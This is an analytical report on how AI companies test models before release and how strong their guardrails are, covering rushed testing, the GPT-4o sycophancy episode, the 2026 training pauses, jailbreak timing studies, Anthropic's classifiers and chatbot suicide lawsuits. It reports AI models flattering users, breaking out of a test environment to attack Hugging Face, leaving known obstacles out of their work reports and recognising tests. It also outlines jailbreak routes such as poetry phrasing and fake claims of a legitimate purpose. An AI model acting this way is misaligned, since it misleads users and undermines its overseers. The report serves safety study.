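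Testing at OpenAI was also reportedly rushed in 2026. *Сотрудники OpenAI предупреждали о рисках ИИ, но их проигнорировали* (2026), the Russian newspaper MK's summary of a New York Times investigation, describes two employees who warned managers, months before new models came out, that testing lacked proper controls. Management reportedly wanted the tests done faster to meet the release dates. The summary doesn't give the time allowed for testing, so this case is hard to compare with the earlier ones.

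### Why nobody wanted to wait

In its 2022 review of how people misused GPT-3, OpenAI wrote that more powerful systems would often take longer to evaluate and align, which would mean giving up immediate profits. It also recalled that it had worried in its 2018 charter about a race that left no time for adequate precautions. Testing times then got shorter as the models got more powerful. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition from companies such as Meta, Google and xAI.

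When releases are more frequent, each week of testing takes up a larger share of the time between them. Twenty business days of testing take four calendar weeks, or 38% of the 73 days between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. A company can recover some of that time by giving testers a checkpoint while it finishes the model, and OpenAI has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But testers who have only the checkpoint can't find problems that the last rounds of training introduce.

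Google's response to ChatGPT is an early example of haste. Google had limited its conversational model, LaMDA, to small public trials. It then announced a chatbot called Bard on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch and a day before Microsoft presented the new Bing. Google's advertisement showed Bard making a false claim about the James Webb Space Telescope, and the market value of Google's parent company fell by about $100 billion after the press reported the error. Google still opened Bard to the public the following month.

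In April 2025 OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework to let it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The company said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the Financial Times report, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the updated framework.

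Such a clause can be reasonably defended. If anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI prevents less harm by withholding the same help. But rivals can reason the same way. If three companies each promise full safeguards unless a competitor lowers its own, the least careful of them can release the other two from their promises. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards stay stronger than the rival's limits the damage, but they could still be very weak if the rival has almost none.

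Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for what its models could do. Under version 3 of the policy, in force since 24 February, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It can therefore keep training in a close race, when its safeguards are most likely to have fallen behind, though it can still choose to stop.

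### The update that users liked

More testing time helps only if the tests measure the right thing and the company acts on the results. OpenAI learned this from an update to GPT-4o that it finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The new version was sycophantic and flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI acknowledged that this raised safety concerns about mental health and emotional dependence on the chatbot.

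OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened. The company had combined several changes that each looked good separately. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI adds up several reward signals with different weights:

total reward = w_main × r_main + w_feedback × r_feedback

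In an invented example, an honest answer scores 0.9 on the main signal and 0.5 on user feedback, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, the honest answer scores higher overall, by 0.82 to 0.66. If both weights are 0.5, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.70, and training pushes the model towards flattery. OpenAI believed that its changes had a similar effect, together weakening the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

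The tests before launch mostly looked good. OpenAI's standard sets of questions showed no problem, and the small number of users who got the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, though staff had been discussing the risk for some time and OpenAI's written standards for its models discouraged it. The safety tests that could block a release mainly covered harm by malicious users, whereas the danger in this case was to the user.

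A few of the expert testers who talked to the model before launch reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy. OpenAI had to decide whether a few people's impressions justified holding back an update with good scores. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April OpenAI knew something was wrong with the update, and late that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. So the flattering model was in general use for about four days, in a product with 500 million weekly users. OpenAI didn't say how many of them had received bad advice, and it would have been hard to find out.

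Afterwards the company said that behaviour problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch even if they couldn't be proven with numbers. It added sycophancy tests to the launch process and planned to let volunteers try some releases early. It also promised to announce even subtle updates. In the year since GPT-4o's launch, it had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, about one every ten weeks. It hadn't announced this one in advance because it expected users to barely notice.

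Of these commitments, letting human judgement overrule good scores is the most valuable and the hardest to keep. A sycophantic model is popular in the short run, so a manager who blocks it has to turn down something users appear to want.

### The case for learning from real use

Companies often say that they can't find every problem before release. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft said in February 2023. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes him and criticizes this approach. For rare faults, the arithmetic supports his claim. If a fault appears in one conversation in a million, testers would need about 3 million conversations for a 95% chance of finding it. A hundred testers who each hold 50 conversations a day would take 600 days. But if 500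 million users each hold one conversation in a week, the fault appears about 500 times that week. A company that first releases the product to 1% of them should see about five cases, which may be enough to notice the fault and fix it before the other 495 or so occur.

Automated tests can get through 3 million conversations much faster, but they cover only conversations that somebody thought to simulate. Real users do things that nobody thought of, as OpenAI learned from the misuse of GPT-3. It reported in 2022 that academic tests often didn't reflect the misuse it saw in practice. Testing also can't detect habits that users haven't formed yet. After the sycophancy episode, OpenAI said it had come to recognize how many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it hadn't seen as much even a year earlier.

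Still, a gradual release only works if the company recognizes the fault when it appears. The A/B test of the GPT-4o update was a gradual release, but it misled OpenAI because it recorded whether users liked the answers. A larger trial would probably just have made OpenAI more confident that they did. Snap also released My AI in stages, first to subscribers and then to everyone, but it widened access before fixing the problems outsiders had shown it.

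Testing a model by releasing it also raises a question of fairness, because users get the bad advice while the company learns from it and earns revenue. Most people who talked to the sycophantic GPT-4o didn't know they were trying out an update. OpenAI's plan for volunteer trials is fairer, but volunteers are probably more experienced than the average user and less likely to be children or in distress, so they may not run into the failures that matter most.

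For some harms, five cases are too many. A company can apologize for an insulting reply and patch the model, but it can't undo a disease outbreak that its chatbot helped someone start. The 1% calculation also holds only if faults appear at random, and someone planning an attack will try to get into the trial group. For dangerous abilities, whom a company admits therefore matters much more than how many people it admits. Open-weight models have no second stage, because the developer can't take back the first copies.

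Gradual release is therefore a good policy for failures that are frequent enough to detect, mild enough to tolerate and easy to reverse. Testing for other failures has to happen before release, and for the most capable models even that may be too late if it begins only when training ends. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and one of them had not been released.

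### The brakes of 2026

That incident led to the clearest slowdown so far. Fortune (2026) reported that some safety experts thought OpenAI's own rules might already have required it to pause development. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks, the highest in its framework. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was pausing some work on the model.

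Eleven days later, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, according to the statement quoted in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) adds that the company moved resources towards safety. OpenAI later wrote, in its account of preparing Astra, that the large run restarted on 28 August.

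OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in September, at first to a limited set of organizations. Only a small group of testers got the model's full cyber abilities, and ordinary ChatGPT subscribers were due to get the restricted version within days. Limiting access according to who the users were fits the argument about dangerous abilities.

OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but cancelled the launch in late September after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company said the model wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorized or at telling them what it had done. OpenAI had promised after the sycophancy update to treat behavioural faults like these as grounds for blocking a launch, and in this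 case it did so despite the commercial cost.

OpenAI paused training of its most capable systems again. By mid-November it had only recently resumed, after cutting the models off from the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra and a companion model, GPT-6.2 Sol. The next day, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company now requires safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI said such requirements "slow the pace of model releases".

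The release dates don't show much slowing yet. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, about the same as the interval between Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 the previous winter. OpenAI cancelled one planned version but released a replacement only about seven weeks later.

The new models also had known weaknesses. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes their system card, in which OpenAI says it changed how readily the models refuse high-risk requests after finding that their resistance to jailbreaks had got worse. They scored about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A similar problem was one of OpenAI's reasons for withholding GPT-6.1. Without GPT-6.1's scores, outsiders can't tell how much the company improved the model and how far it relied on other safeguards. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed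 more signs of knowing when it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring however long the tests last.

Anthropic's delay came earlier in the process. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved pre-training, the long first stage of training, from November to January for its next model. According to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, no incident prompted the decision. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's parameters from theft and improve its alignment, and it was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work. Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart.

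Anthropic is also introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help improve future ones (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). The wait is longer than most of the outside tests in the table, and it covers use inside the company, which a test tied to the public launch can miss. Anthropic made these changes voluntarily and could reverse them; in February it dropped its pledge to pause. Amodei has asked for laws that would bind every company.

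More than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said many employees no longer believed that the most powerful internal models could be released safely, and some thought that training of new models should stop entirely. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even if doing so hurt the company. The sources are anonymous and the models are secret, so outsiders can't check how widespread or well founded these fears are.

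In early December 2026, OpenAI had still not released GPT-6.1 Astra and was training its models again without live internet access, while Anthropic's next pre-training run was due in January. Neither company had announced a general halt to releases, as Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) points out. OpenAI began adding a version of GPT-6.2 Sol for everyday conversation to ChatGPT on 23 November. On 2 December it agreed to offer its Astra models to more developers and businesses through a coding tool owned by SpaceX, according to *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026).

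## How much stronger have guardrails become?

Some of the best evidence is in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Staff at this UK government body pose as attackers and record how long they take to get past a model's guardrails. They look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many kinds of harmful request to the same system. For requests about misusing biology, an expert needed 10 minutes to find one for a leading model, but finding one for another model released six months later took more than seven hours. The jailbreaks worked on 98% of attempts against the older model and 89% against the newer one. The Institute has found universal jailbreaks for every system it has tested.

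It makes sense to measure how long experts take to break a system's guardrails. Experts can still break every system, so a pass-or-fail test would always give the same result. The hours they need also give some idea of how many people could do it. The Institute expects that a novice would need far longer.

But the two figures describe somewhat different tasks. The expert found and used a weakness in the older model that was already public, but had to develop a new attack for the newer one. Whoever discovered the public weakness probably spent more than 10 minutes on it, so the older model may have been harder to break when it was new than the comparison suggests. And if someone published the seven-hour attack and the developer didn't fix the weakness, the next attacker might need only minutes to break the newer model.

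Two models can't establish a trend either. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes a roughly 40-fold improvement "between model generations", which makes it sound like a general rate. At that rate, a model released another six months later would take 280 hours to break, which the Institute doesn't claim. The Institute also warns that a model can comply with a harmful request but give information that is wrong or that a novice couldn't use.

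In February 2026 the AI Security Institute introduced an automated attack technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The hours experts need to find a jailbreak will become a less useful measure of guardrail strength as software does more of the searching.

### Where the improvement is, and where it isn't

Progress has been very uneven. The Institute's experts needed 30 minutes to get past the safeguards against biological misuse on one developer's recent model, and more than ten times as long on another's. On one model, they needed 5 hours to find a universal jailbreak for biological requests but only 10 minutes to find one for other harmful requests. Breaking an open-weight model, whose owner can cheaply remove its refusals, took 20 minutes, compared with 5 hours for a well-defended closed model.

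One reason is that developers build some of their classifiers for a single category of misuse. They can also block requests about biological weapons aggressively without losing many customers, whereas blocking requests for persuasive writing or computer code as aggressively would make the product much worse. Even within biology, some models answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak.

The Institute tested whether guardrails improve automatically as models become more capable, using data from a public competition in which people attacked AI agents, systems that take actions with tools over many steps. It compared each model's resistance to attack with its score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and got an R² of 0.097, meaning that differences in score accounted for about 10% of the variation in resistance. That relationship is far too weak for a developer to rely on.

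The Institute concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on the effort and resources that go into them. Its researcher Davies gave the same explanation in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025). This is plausible, but the correlation alone doesn't establish it, because the Institute compared resistance with capability and didn't measure effort. If this is right, companies can choose to have better guardrails, but a company in a hurry can also release a much more capable model with guardrails no better than before.

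The competition was about agents, which face a threat that the biological tests don't cover, called prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, to divert it from what its user wants. Bengio and colleagues found that sophisticated attackers using this method succeed about half the time within ten attempts. An attacker who plants text on a popular website may get far more than ten, since every agent that visits the page is another attempt.

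### Classifiers trained from a written list

The Institute links the progress on biological misuse to several steps companies took, including working harder to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks and adding real-time monitoring. One example of such monitoring is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, discussed earlier, which were introduced in early 2025. Anthropic has published a lot about how it trained and tested them.

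The company started with a written list of what to allow and what to block. For chemical weapons, *Constitutional Classifiers* lists "explaining high-school chemistry" as allowed and "purifying restricted chemicals" as forbidden. A model without safety training then wrote requests in all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers. The company expanded this set by translating, paraphrasing, or rewriting the examples in the style of known jailbreaks, and had a model invent new attacks. It trained one language model to classify requests and another to classify answers, and added ordinary harmless requests to the training data to limit false alarms.

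Classifying answers is harder, because users see the text as the model produces it. After each token, the classifier has to estimate whether the whole answer will turn out to be harmful. Most of its training loss is therefore a sum over every position in the answer:

loss = Σ −log P(correct label | answer so far)

Suppose a harmful answer has three tokens, and the classifier puts the probability of harm at 20% after the first, 60% after the second and 95% after the third. The losses are 1.61, 0.51 and 0.05. The first token's loss is the largest, so training pushes the classifier to recognize harm earlier.

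The finished system permanently stops an answer as soon as one token's score crosses the threshold, so a single false alarm is enough to ruin a long harmless answer. During training, the team therefore switched gradually from using each token's own score in the loss to using the highest score so far. If a harmless answer of 100 tokens scores 90% at the tenth token and very little elsewhere, the original loss counts the mistake once, adding 2.3. The new loss counts it at the tenth token and every later one, 91 times in total, so training discourages isolated spikes much more strongly. The team didn't use the new loss from the start because it could make training unstable.

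Anthropic tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it, and about 183 actively took part. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak covering ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. An automatic grader counted an answer as successful if it scored at least half as well on the relevant details as answers from a model without safeguards. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours and submitted 113 reports, none of which got successful answers to all ten questions.

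One report seemed to show a successful attack, but Anthropic traced the result to a software error that let an answer continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier flagged it. The company didn't count this against the classifier, which is fair when judging the method. But a real attacker would still have kept the information, so a test of the classifier alone would have missed a serious fault.

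The bigger problem with the prototype was that it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot service, which is too much for a product people would want to use. Anthropic then built the cheaper version, which refused only slightly more real conversations than Claude did without classifiers. Anthropic reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-generated jailbreak attempts succeeded against safety training alone, compared with 4.4% when this version's classifiers were added. The strong result against human attackers and the low refusal rate therefore come from different systems. The extra refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so they affected chemists and students more.

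Another comparison suggests that safety training added little protection against people trying hard to get around it. Anthropic tried a sample of prompts from the bounty programme on models with different protections. The success rate was 16% with no safety training, 14% with it, 2% with an added input classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The rate without safety training was low, probably because participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers no longer contained the forbidden details.

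Anthropic's researchers also argue that partial success would be much less useful to an attacker than it sounds, because making a weapon takes many steps. Their most successful participant got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. In a simplified version of their calculation, someone who needs detailed help with ten steps, and has a 60% chance of getting it for each, has a 0.6% chance of getting it for all ten (0.6^10). But this treats the steps as independent and equally hard. In the bounty programme, more than 30 reports succeeded on the easiest question and only four on the hardest. An attacker may also know some of the steps already, or learn them from a textbook.

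### The public challenge and the second version

In February 2025 Anthropic put a protected model online for a week and invited the public to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged that one of them had found a universal jailbreak and that another had come close. Together, the 339 participants spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. That total isn't directly comparable to the Institute's seven hours, which are for a single expert.

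The participants had some advantages over a real attacker. They learned from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, which someone building a weapon might find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also didn't change the classifiers during the week, though in normal use it could have investigated people who kept triggering them and fixed the weaknesses. On the other hand, a real attacker can take longer than a week and has no reason to tell Anthropic what worked.

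Cunningham and colleagues report that, in further testing of the original design, attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of eight questions. Four of these attacks worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find. The later classifier that reads requests and answers together had 2 high-risk vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries. One of those worked on all eight questions and took 100 hours to find.

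This classifier used about 50% more computing than the original pair, so the team looked for ways to use less. One component, a linear probe, needs hardly any computing of its own. It multiplies the main model's activations by learned weights and adds up the results to give a score for harm. In training, the team averaged the probe's scores over a window of neighbouring tokens so that one odd token couldn't make a whole answer look harmful. In the final system, the probe screens first, and a probe and a separate classifier together judge what it flags.

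Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* reports that the new system needs about 1% more computing. Over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, testers found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

The saving is large, but the evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker than it looks. At the original design's rate, testers would find an average of 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts. If vulnerabilities turn up at random, they would still find one or none about 12% of the time with no improvement in the system. Testers in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak in an intermediate version, but outside experts then found some, using automated tools and substantial effort. The experts' results are probably a better guide than the bounty programme's to what a well-funded attacker could do.

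Even a successful jailbreak may make the model's answers less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of the questions on a difficult version of GPQA correctly, but it scored 32% and 49% under two of the attacks that Cunningham and colleagues studied. Someone who used these attacks to get weapon instructions might receive wrong ones and not realize it. But accuracy fell less under one attack than the other, which suggests that attackers can find methods that preserve more of it, and the team expects that they will.

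### Teaching the model to use the rules

Unlike classifiers, OpenAI's deliberative alignment tries to change how the main model behaves. Introduced in December 2024 for models that reason at length before they answer, it teaches a model the text of the safety rules. In earlier safety training, a model had to infer the rules from many examples of good and bad answers.

OpenAI first gives a model a request and the relevant parts of its safety policy. The model reasons about how the policy applies and then answers. Another model, which also has the policy, grades the results, and OpenAI keeps the good ones as training examples. It then removes the policy from the prompts and trains the model to produce the same reasoning and answers, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. In a further stage of reinforcement learning, a grader with access to the policy rewards answers that follow it.

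This could help with both causes of jailbreaks that Wei and colleagues identified. A model that reasons first can work out what a strangely worded request means before deciding whether to help. It can also weigh an instruction not to refuse against a rule that requires it to refuse. OpenAI reported that the method both made its models more resistant to jailbreaks and reduced false refusals, whereas moving a classifier's threshold can't do both.

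Reasoning isn't enough by itself, though. Infosecurity Magazine's *All Major LLMs Exposed to Multi-Turn Manipulation, Warn Researchers* describes tests by Cisco, which sells security products, in which xAI's Grok became much more vulnerable when its reasoning mode was on. Whether reasoning helps probably depends on whether the developer has trained the model to use it for safety. The Institute mentions deliberative alignment among the measures that came before the progress it saw, but companies had added several layers of protection, and the Institute's timings don't show how much each contributed.

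OpenAI introduced another change, called safe completions, with GPT-5 in August 2025. Ordinary refusal training teaches a model to judge the request and then either answer in full or decline. This works badly when an honest person and a criminal would ask the same question. Safe-completion training scores the model's answer instead. Answers that break the safety policy are penalized, and the penalty grows with the seriousness of the breach. Among answers that comply, more helpful ones receive a higher reward.

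The best-scoring reply to a doubtful request is therefore often a partial one. The woman locked out of her shed might get a general explanation of how locks work and advice to call a locksmith, and a burglar who asked the same question would get the same answer. A wrong guess about who is asking then does less damage either way. But a patient attacker may be able to combine acceptable partial answers, and the model cannot detect what he has already learned elsewhere.

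### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues also tested how well models resist attack after dangerous material is filtered out of their training data. They used a list of terms to find documents that might bear on biological threats, then a classifier to decide which to remove. Models trained on the remaining text showed no measured loss of other abilities, and they resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens about such threats. By comparison, fine-tuning on ten harmful examples had been enough to undo most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in the prompt, so filtering protects much less when a model can search the web.

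In its 2025 report, the Institute called such results early evidence and said it was unclear how targeted and effective filtering would be in practice. The AI Security Institute's own assessment of filtering in open-weight protein models, published in October 2026, found the method effective and selective but not necessarily durable against fine-tuning. Protein models learn from biological sequences rather than ordinary prose, so this finding doesn't refute O'Brien and colleagues, but it makes it risky to assume that filtering will survive fine-tuning in every kind of model.

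### Choosing who gets the strongest functions

Filtering is poorly suited to cybersecurity, because people who defend a network also need to know how to find its flaws. *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a May 2026 New York Times article republished by The Indian Express, reports that researchers at LayerX, a security firm, got Claude to attack a network by claiming a legitimate purpose. They had told Anthropic about the loophole weeks earlier, but it was still open. Closing it might have stopped some hackers, but might also have stopped companies from using Claude to test their own defences.

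A developer can avoid some of this dilemma by checking the person instead of the request. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos, a model that could quickly find software vulnerabilities, to a small number of organizations. OpenAI said it would share similar technology only with a limited group of partners. In September OpenAI used a more graduated version of this approach when it released GPT-6 Astra in two tiers.

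Restricting access goes back to the GPT-3 waitlist of 2020, which covered the whole model. With Astra, OpenAI tried to keep one specific set of abilities from people who might misuse them while selling the rest.

The two ways of restricting access also fail differently. Limiting the whole model to a few organizations prevents everyone else from prompting it, so the restriction works unless someone steals the model's parameters or misuses an approved account. If the public gets the same model with some functions blocked, the abilities are probably still there, and the restriction depends on refusals and classifiers that a jailbreak could bypass.

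Even a strict list of users has drawbacks. A small hospital with old software may need help finding its security flaws as badly as a bank does, but it is less likely to have a contact at Anthropic. Others may also be able to rebuild what a company withholds. In October 2026 the Institute published tests of whether coding agents can re-create biological AI tools from limited public information, because an attacker who can do this doesn't need permission to use the original.

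### Are guardrails still easy to defeat?

The New York Times article describes the guardrails of many AI systems as "more like suggestions than barriers". Its main example is a study by researchers in Italy, who got 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls by phrasing harmful requests as poetry. Piercosma Bisconti, one of the researchers, said poetry was just one of many changes of style that could do this. His remark suggests that safety training still has the gaps in coverage that Wei and colleagues described in 2023.

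The article also cites 2025 work by Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania, in which researchers spent less than $50 attacking six models with requests focused on misinformation. They succeeded every time against models from Meta and DeepSeek, and more than 80% of the time against those from Google and OpenAI.

These findings are compatible with the Institute's. Misinformation and home-made bombs are outside the category that developers defend best, and the Institute got past one model's safeguards in only 10 minutes on requests outside biology. The article also reports the poetry result as a count of systems, so a system that gave a harmful answer once counts the same as one that did so every time. A single harmful answer is much easier to get than a method that works on nearly every question in a field.

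Anthropic told the newspaper that its protections have many layers and that "bypassing one doesn't bypass the others". That is a good reply to a study of the model alone, but a weaker one to the Institute, whose universal jailbreaks worked against products with several layers. Some of the critics have a commercial interest too. Fredrikson, who told the newspaper that determined people can get past guardrails, runs a company that helps others secure their AI, and LayerX sells security.

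Government auditors, who have no such product to sell, also got past the guardrails. In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, secretly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, two with a bombing scenario and two with a scenario about an attack on the electrical grid. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that safeguards activated on all four, but investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), outside experts confirmed that the suggested explosives would detonate and that the grid attack would have an effect.

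The GAO's 12 hours can't be compared with the Institute's seven, because the GAO's investigators were putting together an entire plan, partly from outside sources and their own experience, and weren't looking for a universal jailbreak. They ran one test on each platform, which is too few to rank the companies. They also didn't check how far they would have got with an ordinary search engine, a point Anthropic raised, so the tests show that the guardrails failed but not how much the chatbots helped.

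IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) also mentions some flawed responses, including inaccurate maps and a suggested attack date that didn't match any scheduled event. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended.

All four companies said they had strengthened their safeguards since then. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra the requests behind 325 of the responses and reported more refusals and safer alternatives. Nobody outside the company has verified this. Even if it is accurate, it probably overstates the improvement, because the investigators had chosen their requests to get past an older model and would have tried others if the new one had refused.

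Guardrails on biological requests are stronger than most, but they can still be bypassed. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, July 2026) reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons out of major chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%. That figure is for the worst-performing model, and getting some information is easier than getting the detailed answers that Anthropic's testers needed. Still, the result is hard to reconcile with any suggestion that bypassing guardrails now normally takes seven hours of expert work across the industry.

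If the best-defended chatbot refuses a request, the user can also switch to an open-weight model and strip out its refusals. Noam Schwartz, who runs the security company Alice, told The New York Times that this had been very complicated a year earlier but that "now you can just do it from your phone". By July 2026, the Institute had found that leading open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The stronger guardrails on closed models are therefore most useful for restricting abilities that open models don't yet have.

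## Do guardrails built for short chats hold in long conversations, image tools and agents?

Most of the tests that show guardrails getting stronger involve an attacker who wants a forbidden answer. Many of the worst reported failures since 2024 don't fit that pattern. A lonely teenager who talks to a chatbot every night isn't trying to get past its guardrails, and there may be no single message that a classifier should have blocked. Image editors can cause harm from a few innocent words, and agents can cause it when nobody has made a harmful request.

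### Character.AI

Character.AI's app lets people create and talk to chatbots that imitate celebrities, fictional characters and other personalities. People use it for role-play and companionship, so long conversations are central to the app. Microsoft could cap Bing Chat at five turns and still have a search engine, but the same cap would have left Character.AI with little to offer.

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after talking to Character.ai's chatbots. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026), she alleged that he felt he had fallen in love with a chatbot named after a *Game of Thrones* character, and that the company neither told a parent nor offered help when he expressed suicidal thoughts.

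No court decided whether that was true. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the case continue and said she was "not prepared" to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech "at this stage", according to the Free Speech Center. A ruling at that stage addresses whether the claims could succeed if the alleged facts are true. Character.AI and Google settled the case in January 2026 and also agreed to settle suits by families in other states.

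Kentucky's attorney general, Russell Coleman, sued Character.AI that same month, and in October he filed a version without the original redactions. It alleges that in 2025 the company's chatbots encouraged users, some of them children, to hurt or starve themselves. The Straits Times' *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, US lawsuit alleges* notes that the circumstances of these chats are unclear. If an investigator steered the chatbot into such a reply, the transcript shows that the guardrails could fail, but not that they failed to protect a child in trouble. The filing also cites a user's March 2025 email to the company's help centre about an abusive chatbot. If the email is genuine, the company had at least one warning from outside.

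Character.AI has since added protections, and in November 2025 it ended open-ended chats for users under 18. *Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges* (Oberoi, 2026) describes how the reporter tried to reproduce the alleged behaviour and failed. This is mildly encouraging, but it was one person's informal check, and a few trial chats are weak evidence of how the chatbots behave over months of use.

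Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users when it filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Harrison Dupré (2026) wrote in *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* that nobody who had followed the company for a while would have been surprised. But the company also faced copyright claims over its characters, so the bankruptcy isn't clear evidence that unsafe products get punished.

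### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 26 August. Their *First Amended Complaint* includes claims that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn people about it. They allege that the chatbot validated their son's most self-destructive thoughts and helped him plan his death.

The complaint alleges that OpenAI's own systems flagged 377 of the messages (Arshad, 2025, *Lawyers for parents who claim ChatGPT encouraged their son to kill himself*). It also alleges that OpenAI could block users who asked for copyrighted material but chose not to do the same in conversations about self-harm (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*).

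OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said in a court filing that he had reported recurring suicidal thoughts from several years before he used the chatbot, and that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis services or trusted people more than 100 times. It also blamed his "misuse" of the product. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Raine had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the complaint quoted selectively from the chats and that the company gave the court the transcripts under seal.

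The two sides' numbers conflict less than they appear to. If ChatGPT pointed Raine towards help more than 100 times, it responded to signs of danger more than 100 times, and he could still keep talking to it. A referral is a sensible response to the first sign of danger, but it isn't enough by the fiftieth. We can't tell from the counts whether a stronger response, such as ending the chat or alerting a parent, would have saved him.

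### Why length matters

In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), published on the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". In its example, ChatGPT suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide, but after many messages gives an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. OpenAI was describing the product in general and made no admission about Raine.

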